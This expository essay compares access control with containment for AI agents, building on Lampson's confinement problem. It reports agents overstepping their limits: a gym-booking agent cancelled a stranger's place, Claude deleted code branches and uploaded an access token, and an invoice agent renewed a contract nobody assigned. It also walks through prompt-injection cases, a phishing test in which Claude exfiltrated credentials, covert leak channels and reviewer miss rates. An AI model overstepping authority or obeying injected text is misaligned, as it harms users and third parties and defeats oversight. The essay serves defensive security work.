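# Containment versus authentication and authorisation for AI agents: what counts as a leak, and why one leaked bit can matter

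## Agents, permissions and the confinement problem

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Companies usually secure agents the way they secure employees and ordinary software. They establish who or what is making a request (authentication), then decide what that party may do and which resources it may use (authorisation). Together these make up access control, which checks each request. A rival view holds that these checks are not enough, because an agent that has been granted access can still misuse what it receives or pass it on. On this view, the goal should be containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach, affect and disclose, whatever it intends and whoever is steering it. The dispute has only recently been applied to AI, but the underlying problem dates from 1973.

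### One task, from login to email

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from agents, which act on outside services. An agent's model chooses these actions while it runs. Clicking a button in an older program is an unambiguous request, but an agent has to infer from a sentence or a forwarded email what its user has asked for and how much authority the request gives it.

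An employee might ask an agent to read a folder of forty supplier contracts and email a colleague in finance a summary of the renewal dates. Authentication comes first, and it happens twice. The agent's software has to prove its identity to the file server, and the employee has to log in and delegate some permissions to it. South keeps these steps separate because many systems today log an agent's actions as if the user had performed them, so nobody can tell afterwards who did what.

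Authorisation comes after authentication. When the agent requests a file, the server checks whether this agent may access it for this person at this time. A careful firm issues a short-lived credential that covers only the contract folder, so a request for the payroll folder fails. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that the agent gets no more access than its task needs.

When the contracts arrive, their text goes into the model's context, the running text from which the model works out its next step. No gate operates at this point because nothing is being requested. The next check comes when the agent calls the email tool, and it is not connected to the earlier check on reading the contracts. The agent is allowed to send mail for this employee, so the call passes. Even if the rule allowed mail only to the finance department, an email to that department could list either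 renewal dates or one supplier's confidential prices and still pass, because the agent, employee, tool and recipient would be the same.

In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observed that access control restricts "the release of information but not its propagation". They also explained why stricter permissions do not solve this problem. To protect a file by permissions alone, its owner would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak it. Such programs already obey a much stronger rule about where information flows, and an access-control list cannot identify them.

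Companies that sell agents now give customers a similar warning. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can approve each reply before it is sent, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive data, which may still leave by another permitted path. South also recognises this gap and recommends adding "guardrails" to access control, such as software that masks personal details in a database record before the model receives it.

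### When the folder contains instructions

So far the agent has done what the employee asked. Suppose one supplier has added a paragraph to its contract asking any AI assistant that reads it to send the other suppliers' prices to an outside address. If the agent treats that paragraph as an instruction, the supplier has carried out a prompt injection.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by academic and industry security researchers, traces the weakness to how language models take in text. The employee's request and the forty contracts reach the model as a single stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts carry authority. Developers can put markers around the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This helps, but persistent attackers have kept getting through.

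OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack that outside researchers had reported to the company. The attack was an email that read like routine follow-up on a staff restructuring, and it worked half the time in testing. OpenAI concluded that filtering the input cannot be the whole defence, and that designers should limit the damage a manipulated agent can do.

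Identity checks do not catch the supplier's paragraph, because the agent is genuine, the employee did delegate the task, and the agent is allowed to use the email tool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by the company that makes the Claude models, reports that after a poisoned input has steered an agent into sending data out, investigators find a log entry for "a successful, authorized API call". A narrower permission would have helped in the supplier case, since a credential that only allowed mail to finance would have blocked the email to the outside address.

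The firm can also put it out of reach by restricting the environment where the agent's code runs. To pull dates out of forty documents, the agent will probably write a short program and run it. A careful firm runs such code in a sandbox, a restricted environment such as a container or virtual machine, which here would hold the contract folder and nothing else from the employee's computer. Any traffic or data that leaves the sandbox is egress. An egress rule could allow traffic to the company's mail server and block every other destination, whether the attempt came from the employee, the supplier's paragraph or a mistake by the model. If the mail server also refuses to send to outside addresses, the prices stay in the company.

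Containment and access control start to look alike here, since a list of permitted destinations is also a list of permissions. But access control depends on who is asking and what somebody has granted them, while a sandbox applies the same limits to everything inside it. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, makes roughly this distinction, using sandboxing to determine whether an agent can reach a resource and bounded authority to determine what it may do there. Neither controls what the agent writes in the permitted email. The sandbox has to let the summary out because sending it is the agent's task.

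### The customer, the service and the bill

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) starts from the same gap. Several users share a computer, and one of them, the customer, gives data to a program, the service, that belongs to someone else. If the service prepares tax returns, for example, the customer has to give it confidential figures. The service's owner needs to learn enough to charge for the work but must not learn the figures.

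Lampson assumed it was already known how to stop the service from opening files the customer had not given it access to. The service could still do its job badly, but the customer would then have the wrong output as evidence and could claim redress. It could also pass the customer's data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. Lampson required a solution to work on any program, including one written to leak. Such a program may stop working under confinement, as long as it cannot leak.

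The note then lists ways the data can leak. The service may remember the data and give it to its owner the next time the owner calls it. It may write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send it in a message to a program that the owner controls. The service's bill may also carry some of the data, and it helps to measure that leak in bits.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to "Does this contract lapse this year?" gives one bit to somebody who thinks the odds are even, but only about 0.47 of a bit on average to somebody who puts them at nine to one. Each further bit doubles the number of cases a message can distinguish, so ten bits can identify one item among 1,024 and twenty bits one among about a million.

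The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the customer cannot block it, and the service can hide data in the amount. If the customer can check a bill to the nearest pound but cannot check the pence, the service can choose any of a hundred endings, which carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, with every bill. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that getting it to zero would take much more. Running time can also leak data if the owner pays for the computing, because the owner then sees how much the service used.

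The last two routes convey information without an ordinary message. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another has it open, so a program can signal yes or no to another by whether it keeps a file open. The service can also vary how heavily it computes or uses the disk, and a program running alongside can observe the change in the machine's performance. That signal is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can still carry a message reliably however small the effect, provided it is not zero.

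Lampson sorted all these routes into three kinds of channel, and each has a counterpart in the contract task.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's case | Counterpart in the contract task |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: stored data that the service can write and an unconfined program can read | Files, file locks | A shared folder, or notes the agent keeps between tasks |
| Legitimate: an output that the service is supposed to produce | The bill | The emailed summary |
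| Covert: something not meant to carry information at all | The effect on system load | The timing of the agent's requests to an outside website |

Here the employee is the customer and the agent is the service. Lampson's 1973 service leaked because its owner had written it to leak. With an agent, the owner's role is less fixed, because the agent can leak to anyone who can influence it and observe something it does. The supplier with the extra paragraph may be able to do both.

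### Lampson's rules, and his doubt

Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Given that, the rule he named total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, is enough to guarantee confinement. He judged this rule quite impractical because he counted every transfer of control that the program causes as a call. Opening a file is a call on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages shared resources, and the file-lock example shows that even such an innocent-looking call can leak information. Input and output, memory paging and processor time-sharing also involve the supervisor, without an explicit request from the program.

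His replacement rule, transitivity, requires that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must also run confined. Trusting a program here means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program to do so. The supervisor cannot itself run confined, so the customer has to trust it. For the contract agent, the document converter, the mail server and any second agent that takes over part of the job must each be trusted or run under the same confinement.

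The service can still leak information through the bill and the system load. Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer can write the bill much as companies write industrial purchase orders: the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may refuse the order. For covert channels, the supervisor has to force the program's visible behaviour to match the customer's specification, by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. This may be inefficient. A customer willing to accept some leakage can use fewer resources by limiting the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry per use or per second.

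Masking works better for a bill than for an agent's email, because a customer can compute a price from a formula, but an employee who could specify the summary in advance would not need the agent. The employee can still restrict the email's form. If the email may contain only a renewal month for each of the forty contracts, chosen from the next five years, its contents can carry at most 40 × log₂ 60, or about 236 bits, whereas a page of free prose can carry thousands.

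Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, reads Lampson as suspecting that guarantees may be routinely impossible in even moderately complicated systems. Lampson's 1973 text is a little more hopeful. He called the number of channels through a supervisor "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible if its designers listed every channel and blocked each one. But he did not expect there to be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as complete. His case for a trustworthy supervisor therefore depends on a list that he thought nobody could certify, even for systems less complex than an agent with a shell, a browser and a mail account.

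### Confinement and containment

Confinement restricts only the flow of information. If the supplier's paragraph had led the agent to delete the other contracts, or to accept a renewal on bad terms, confinement would still have held, because no secret would have left the company. Containment also covers these harms. Anthropic uses the word in this broad sense, to mean limits on what an agent can do, which its engineers enforce with sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls. Conversely, a sandbox can prevent nearly all damage to a firm's files and still let the price list leave in an approved email.

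Sabelfeld and Myers point out that some researchers use "confinement" to mean only that a program cannot improperly give its access rights to others. Lampson's definition is stricter and forbids leaking even partial information about the confidential input. The strictest related formal property is noninterference, which requires that what an outsider observes does not depend on the secret. Schroeder de Witt adds strategic confinement, for cases where the sender and receiver can reason about which small piece of information is worth passing.

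People who secure agents disagree about how much of this burden each tool can bear. Those who favour better permissions see identity and authorisation as the root of the matter, and a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, goes as far as calling every agent security problem "an identity and authorization problem wearing a different mask". Those who put containment first, Anthropic's engineers among them, would build hard limits into the agent's environment before trying to steer its behaviour. Others doubt that containment can carry the load alone, because a capable enough agent may find the flaw in whatever holds it, a worry that the cryptographer Matthew Green takes up in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

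## The case for better identity and permissions

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book gym classes for him. The agent ran on software called OpenClaw and within minutes found a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym meant to allow, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), which quotes the report. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested the booking system on the person in first place, who was now off the list. Andrew asked it to undo this, but it could not, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

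CoSAI (2026) calls the removal "unprompted", which slightly overstates it, because Andrew had asked for a higher place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described the removal as an unintended way of meeting his request and said he had not explicitly approved it. CoSAI classes two other incidents from that summer as containment failures, but not this one, because the gym agent never escaped from anything.

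No sandbox would have stopped the agent from cancelling somebody else's place. Even if Andrew had run it in a sealed virtual machine that could connect only to the gym's server, the agent would have needed that connection to book a class. It could have sent the cancellation over the same connection, and a rule that filters by destination has to allow both requests or block both. The gym's server should have checked that the place belonged to the account making the request, but it did not. In CoSAI's analysis, the limits on the agent covered which requests it could send but not whose reservation it could change.

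So the case is good evidence that isolation cannot replace authorisation. Andrew could not have repaired the gym's server. He could have put a filter between the agent and the gym to block cancellations of other people's places, but the filter would have needed a record of who held each place, and it would then have been enforcing an authorisation rule at the edge of a sandbox. The case is weaker evidence for new systems built for agents, since any booking site needs the missing check, and a person with some technical skill could have used the same gap.

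### Failures of authority

Supporters of better permissions think that most agent failures resemble this one. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026), an independent researcher, extends the argument to prompt injection. An attacker can trick an agent with an email tool into mailing documents out, but an agent without such a tool cannot send them, whatever text it reads. The damage therefore depends on what the agent may do, which is why Muruaga calls prompt injection "an authorization-architecture problem, not solely a model-robustness problem". Wei and Xiong (2026) make a stronger claim in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, that "authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI". Older access control assumed that trusted code fixed in advance which requests a program would make. An agent chooses its own requests and changes them as it works, so in their view somebody has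 to set its authority before it has a plan.

The argument also applies to agents that nobody has attacked. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the payment limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing. OpenAI's guide states the principle as "A runtime credential is not task authority". Permissions that described the task as well as the payment system would make the agent stop and ask.

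### How a person delegates access to an agent

The usual tool for this is OAuth, an open standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. In South's proposal for agents, the employee who wants forty supplier contracts summarised would first log in to the company's authorisation server and approve the agent's request. The server would then issue a token, a digitally signed record that the agent presents with its requests. South wants the token to name both the employee and the agent.

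The next step is to narrow the agent's permissions. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the company creates a token for the task, tied to the employee and the running agent. Software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each of which works for one resource and one kind of action. The contract agent might use one credential to read the contract folder and another to send mail to finance. A separate service can store both credentials so that they never enter the model's context and injected text can't make the agent reveal them.

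When the agent makes a request, a gateway intercepts it and passes it to a policy service, which permits or denies it. The gateway has to sit outside the model. Muruaga points out that an instruction to ask before deleting anything can't replace the gateway, because the model can ignore the instruction or an attacker can override it.

If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, say the ten contracts written in German, the second agent should receive access to those ten files and no mail credential. South calls this scope attenuation and describes two ways to do it. The first agent can ask the authorisation server for a smaller token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder make a more restricted copy on its own. The cryptography prevents holders from removing restrictions.

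Finally, the token expires or somebody revokes it. A time limit alone does little to restrict an agent that can make hundreds of calls in a few seconds, so South suggests also capping the number of operations a token allows. Revocation is harder, because if the employee withdraws the first agent's access, the server may have no way to cancel the restricted copies of the token that agents have already passed along the chain. South calls this problem "largely unsolved", although protocols for broadcasting revocations between companies are under development.

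Much of this already works when one company runs the agent, the tools and the logins, but many operators have not put it in place. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting agents to tools. Two in five offered their tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw. Some of the failures that people now blame on agents may happen because operators did not turn on the available controls.

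### The confused deputy

Even a careful set of tokens doesn't determine whose wishes an agent is serving when it uses them. Programmers met this problem long before AI agents, and it takes its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy had worked at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, and he told what he called a nearly true story about its compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run.

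The compiler's system directory held a file where it recorded statistics on how people used the programming language. The operators let the compiler write to this file by giving it permission to write anywhere in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user who had no permission to write to the billing file named that file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

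Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the list whenever one was added. The underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from both the operators and the user, and could not specify which to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the command covered only authority over files.

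Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the output file. The compiler writes each kind of output using the matching capability. A user who knows the billing file's name can't use it to make the compiler write there, because the name doesn't grant access and the user has no capability for that file to pass on. The operating system no longer has to check whether the compiler's identity entitles it to write to the file.

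Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a security software company, finds the same confusion in today's agents. An agent connected to a file server, a database, an email account and a shell has permission to use all four, so an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a shell command. Semgrep proposes that agents request capabilities for each task. An agent asked to summarise first-quarter reports would receive the right to read only the folder containing them, for a few minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete files, the agent might try to follow it, but the server would refuse because the agent had no capability for deletion. The post describes a design but reports no measurements. During the transition to this design, requests without a capability would still use the old broad permissions.

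Capabilities help an agent less than they helped the compiler. The compiler's programmers decided once which capability went with which output, whereas an agent's model chooses each time, from a context that mixes the employee's words with the supplier's. Capabilities still help the contract agent, because an injected paragraph cannot give it a capability for an outside address. But the paragraph can lead the agent to misuse the capabilities it already has, such as the one for mailing finance.

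### Judging combinations of actions

Permissions that are harmless separately can allow harm when combined. An agent that may read confidential documents and may email outsiders can leak the documents without exceeding either permission, and a gateway that checks each request on its own will approve both requests. Muruaga proposes composition closure, in which the gateway also checks each request against what the agent has already done in the session.

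An agent's scope in this design has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and a list of pairs of action types that it may not combine (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it inherits every forbidden pair in either scope. If "read confidential" and "send outside" are a forbidden pair, the gateway stops an agent that has read a confidential file from messaging outsiders for the rest of the session. The list of forbidden pairs can also include longer ordered sequences, which catch an agent that copies the data somewhere else before sending it.

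Muruaga proves two theorems about this scheme. The first is that a compromised sub-agent can never reach more resources than its parent, provided that scopes only narrow and each sub-agent inherits the budget its parent has already spent. The second is that no series of approved actions can produce an outcome the company wants to prevent, because the gateway will refuse whichever action would complete a listed pair. This theorem assumes that every such outcome requires some pair of action types, that the list contains at least one of these pairs for each outcome, and that the gateway handles requests one at a time. The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in writing a complete list, which the theorem assumes somebody has done.

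Muruaga's tests support this. Muruaga used InjecAgent, a public benchmark of injection attacks, to check whether the gateway's rules would block each attacking action. In AgentDojo, which gives live agents tasks in settings such as banking and office work, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates a model the attacker already controls, so the result does not depend on how well the model resists injection.

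| Benchmark | Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, one forbidden pair left out | Stealing data | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data out | 75–100%, by setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

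When a single forbidden pair was missing, two-fifths of the data thefts succeeded again. Direct harm remained common because one permitted action was enough to cause it, so there was no combination to forbid. Destruction and manipulation fell mostly because of another gateway check, which compares each action with a task description written before the session starts. The classification of tools also matters. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the tools they used to export data were classified as "write" rather than "send".

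The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. Over 949 AgentDojo runs, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of their legitimate tasks when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person gave that approval. Muruaga also compared the gateway with Progent, a system in which administrators write rules for individual tool calls. With hand-written rules, Progent also cut the observed success of attacks to zero with a similar loss of usefulness, so judging combinations of actions has not yet done better on this benchmark than good rules about single actions.

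Some tasks need two permissions that are banned in combination. If the employee asks the agent to write to each supplier about its own renewal terms, the agent must read confidential contracts and send mail outside the company. Muruaga's design allows the task description to lift the ban before the session starts, where the model can't influence the decision. But this removes one safeguard against the supplier's hidden paragraph in exactly the task where the agent has both the prices and a way to send them. The ban also doesn't carry over between sessions. In Muruaga's own tests, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in the next. An agent that keeps notes between tasks has the memory this attack needs, and Lampson raised the same concern about services that retain data.

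### From permissions to effects

A permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail an agent may send, or to whom. Wei and Xiong propose replacing lists of permitted tools with lists of permitted effects. In their model, an effect specifies an action, the thing it acts on, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. Before the agent starts, the user or the company issues a grant listing the effects allowed for that task. For example, a grant could include "disclose the summary to Alice" and "spend up to $50".

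To apply a grant, a checkpoint needs a description of what a request will do before the request runs. Each service therefore publishes a signed effect contract listing everything a given request could cause, including consequences for third parties. The checkpoint approves a request only if the grant includes every effect listed in the request's contract, and it refuses any request for which it has no contract.

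Suppose a document contains the line "also copy finance-bob", and the agent obeys. The contract for that email lists a disclosure to Bob, but the user's grant names only Alice, so the checkpoint blocks the email without the model having to recognise the trick. If the grant had named both Alice and Bob, the document could have influenced the agent to send the email to Bob, but not to anyone outside the grant.

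Wei and Xiong prove five results about the model, and each depends on a condition that engineers would have to meet.

| What the result guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| No sub-agent gains more authority than the original grant | Every handover narrows the grant, and checkpoints verify the credentials |
| Text that the agent reads cannot widen its authority | Grants and effect contracts arrive signed, through a separate channel |
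| Every effect that occurs lies within the grant | The effect contracts are accurate, and every effect passes a checkpoint |
| Agents sharing a budget cannot overspend it | A common ledger checks and reserves each amount in a single step |
| A chain of checkpoints loses no restriction | Each system passes on the rules and data labels with their meaning intact |

The budget result addresses a simple failure: two agents that each have permission to make one purchase will buy two things, even if the user wanted one. The result on chains addresses a less obvious failure, in which a rule is lost as it passes between systems. A rule such as "send this summary to Alice" may become a credential for sending mail, and the mail server then checks only that the credential is valid, so no system enforces the original rule.

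Wei and Xiong's proofs are about a model, and they have not measured a deployed system. None of the fifty-five recent systems they surveyed covers every part of their design. The gym case shows how much the design depends on accurate effect contracts. A grant that only let the agent book classes would have blocked the cancellation. But people also need to cancel their own bookings, and a broader grant would have allowed that. The gym presumably did not know that its cancellation request worked on strangers' bookings, so it would probably have described the request as removing the caller's own place. The checkpoint would then have compared an inaccurate contract with a sensible grant and approved the removal of a stranger's place.

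### Limits the proponents admit

South gives an example of how an agent can leak data even when every permission is correct. A chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent has the officer's permissions, which include access to salary data, so it could reveal salaries to the whole channel. OAuth's designers built it for one person delegating to one application, and there is no standard way to restrict an agent to what everyone in the conversation is allowed to see. Fine-grained rules could help, but South expects any version of them to be complicated.

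Agents that operate a web browser click and type as a person would, so they bypass the checks that companies have placed on requests between programs, and websites can hardly distinguish them from users. People cannot supervise every action either, because those who face thousands of approval requests start accepting them by reflex. South would let users approve a goal in plain language, such as booking travel for a conference, and have software, perhaps with the help of AI, translate it into exact permissions. Wei and Xiong list checking such translations as an open problem. If a translation were wrong, the gateway would enforce the wrong permissions.

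Muruaga accepts that composition closure cannot tell whether a single permitted action is the right one, and does not inspect the details of a request, such as the text of an email. The benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks without outside testers. Wei and Xiong concede that nobody can prove the effect contracts of services whose workings are hidden, and that one service without a checkpoint leaves a gap in the overall protection. Their guarantees also exclude covert channels, which they leave to confinement. The contract agent could send its summary to the right colleague, under a valid grant, and still hide a second message in its choice of words.

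## The case for making containment the goal

Anthropic argues for containment as a way to limit the harm an agent's failure could cause, which it calls the blast radius. It separates this harm from the chance that an agent fails. Better training and safeguards have lowered that chance, but the possible harm keeps growing because agents are more useful when they have more access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year before it published its engineering account in May 2026.

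The argument for making it the goal has four premises:

1. An agent with valid permissions can still make a mistake, or somebody else can steer it.
2. Each step can comply with the rules while the whole sequence leaks.
3. People and models that check an agent's actions miss some of the bad ones.
4. Access controls on a few agents do not bind the other agents they talk to.

Supporters conclude that the limit must be part of the agent's environment, so that it applies whatever the agent tries to do, and that it must cover everything that later receives the data.

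### Valid permissions, wrong actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted while trying to help, misjudge how far an action's effects will spread, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. The company's incident log contains several cases of the first kind, none involving an attack. Claude deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

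The claim that outsiders can still steer agents is more open to dispute, because models have become much harder to manipulate. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models while an automatic reviewer was checking their actions. Even without that reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they did not measure how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work. Adaptation matters because, on a different benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

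Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can never guarantee an attack success rate of zero. The model can tell instructions from documents only by their content, and the attacker writes some of that content, so some text must have a non-zero chance of passing as an instruction. They only sketch a proof, and that chance could be very small. They also say they are not predicting that every deployment will be compromised. The case for containment depends only on the weaker claim that the rate stays above zero for attackers who can keep trying.

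Better resistance to injection would not have helped in an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, because the harmful instruction came from the user and was not hidden in a document. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions from a colleague. One of the setup steps told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. Every run used the same prompt, so the figure doesn't show how often phishing works in general.

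The company has since instructed its automatic reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside, even when the user asks. That would help, but the reviewer still has to recognise what the action does. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have stopped the transfer without anybody judging the request, and a file boundary would have prevented the agent from accessing the credentials.

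### Permitted steps, forbidden results

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or use a hosted service. Both produce the same report, but the hosted service also receives the records. Permission to read the records does not include permission to share them with that service. The same question of permission arises when a second agent reviews the draft.

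The problem is harder when several agents share the work. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes an attack in which outside content enters as ordinary input. A trusted agent turns it into a reasonable-looking subtask and passes it to another agent that can run code or send email. The second agent acts because it trusts the agent that sent the request. Each exchange can look valid when checked, and the violation only becomes clear when somebody traces the instruction back to its source.

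An adversary can also piece together a secret from answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose one agent will tell anyone which suppliers renew in March, and another will give the total value of March's renewals. If only one supplier renews that month, the two answers reveal the value of its contract. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites experiments in which an adversary combined benign answers from several agents to work out facts that none of them had stated. Prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31–39% of these reconstructions.

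Supporters of better permissions can answer this premise by pointing to access control that takes account of earlier activity. Muruaga's gateway already checks each request against the agent's earlier actions in the session. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* similarly requires every action to be authorised against the task and its accumulated state. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks the influence of untrusted text through messages, handovers and tool calls, so that it can block a dangerous combination that no single agent could detect. The premise is therefore a much weaker objection to these systems than to access control that judges each request alone. But the record of earlier activity has to cover every agent and session that handles the data, and a company may not run all of them.

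### What reviewers miss

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command that could change something. They approved about 93% of these prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they gave each one. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. A high rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve most of them too. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were capable of rejecting what Claude proposed.

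A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code.

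The automatic reviewer, a second model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had let through, so adding the tired testers' vetoes to the reviewer's would have raised the total only to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

The automated reviewer does worse on subtler cases. When Anthropic first tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed about 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. When it missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but misread what the user had consented to. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission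 to overwrite the project's shared history.

Fewer misses would mean more interruptions. The reviewer's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first stage flags, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using tasks with deliberately ambiguous scope, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had, partly because the reviewer did not monitor file edits. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside a project without review because developers can inspect those changes later.

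Every safeguard misses something, including sandboxes, so this premise is not enough on its own. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds that if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. Rewording a request may get it past a reviewer that judges meaning, but to send data to an address the network blocks, the attacker must find a flaw in the network rule itself. Hard limits also leave people with less to review. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

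### A few secured agents among many

A company can give each of its own agents an identity, a narrow set of permissions and a gateway, but it can't do this for its suppliers' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Each step leaves any one company with fewer controls. A company can also move from one situation to another without noticing, for instance when a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails.

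Even inside one company, it can become unclear who authorised a request, because agents that receive one tend to assume that somebody has approved it. In Claude Code, a main agent can delegate work to sub-agents. The sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, so any task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still tell that an agent chose it. A similar problem can arise when the sub-agent reports back. If the main agent trusts a summary of a web page more than the page itself, it also gives more trust to any hidden instruction that the summary repeats.

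Yang and colleagues warn that interaction between agents may not be the cause of failures in systems of this kind, because an injection that works on a group of agents might have worked just as well on one. To show that interaction caused the harm, researchers have to repeat the test with the interaction removed, and many studies do not.

Advocates of containment answer the problem of other agents with Lampson's transitivity rule, under which anything a confined program calls must also be trusted or confined. But the rule also limits what containment can do, because a sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Once the contract summary reaches another company's agent, the first company's egress rules no longer apply. To cover everything downstream, the first company has to bring the other agents inside its own boundary or keep the data away from them.

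Hardware may offer a partial third option. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey confidential computing, in which a processor shields a running program and its data even from whoever operates the machine. Before sending anything, a company can ask for cryptographic evidence of exactly which code the recipient is running. If that code includes an egress filter, the company has some assurance that its limit will continue to apply, but if it is just an agent with a mail tool, the company learns little about what the agent will do with the data. Forough and colleagues also warn that protecting one component does not protect the memory stores, tools and message channels around it, and they find no established framework that covers the whole system.

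### The model as an untrusted component

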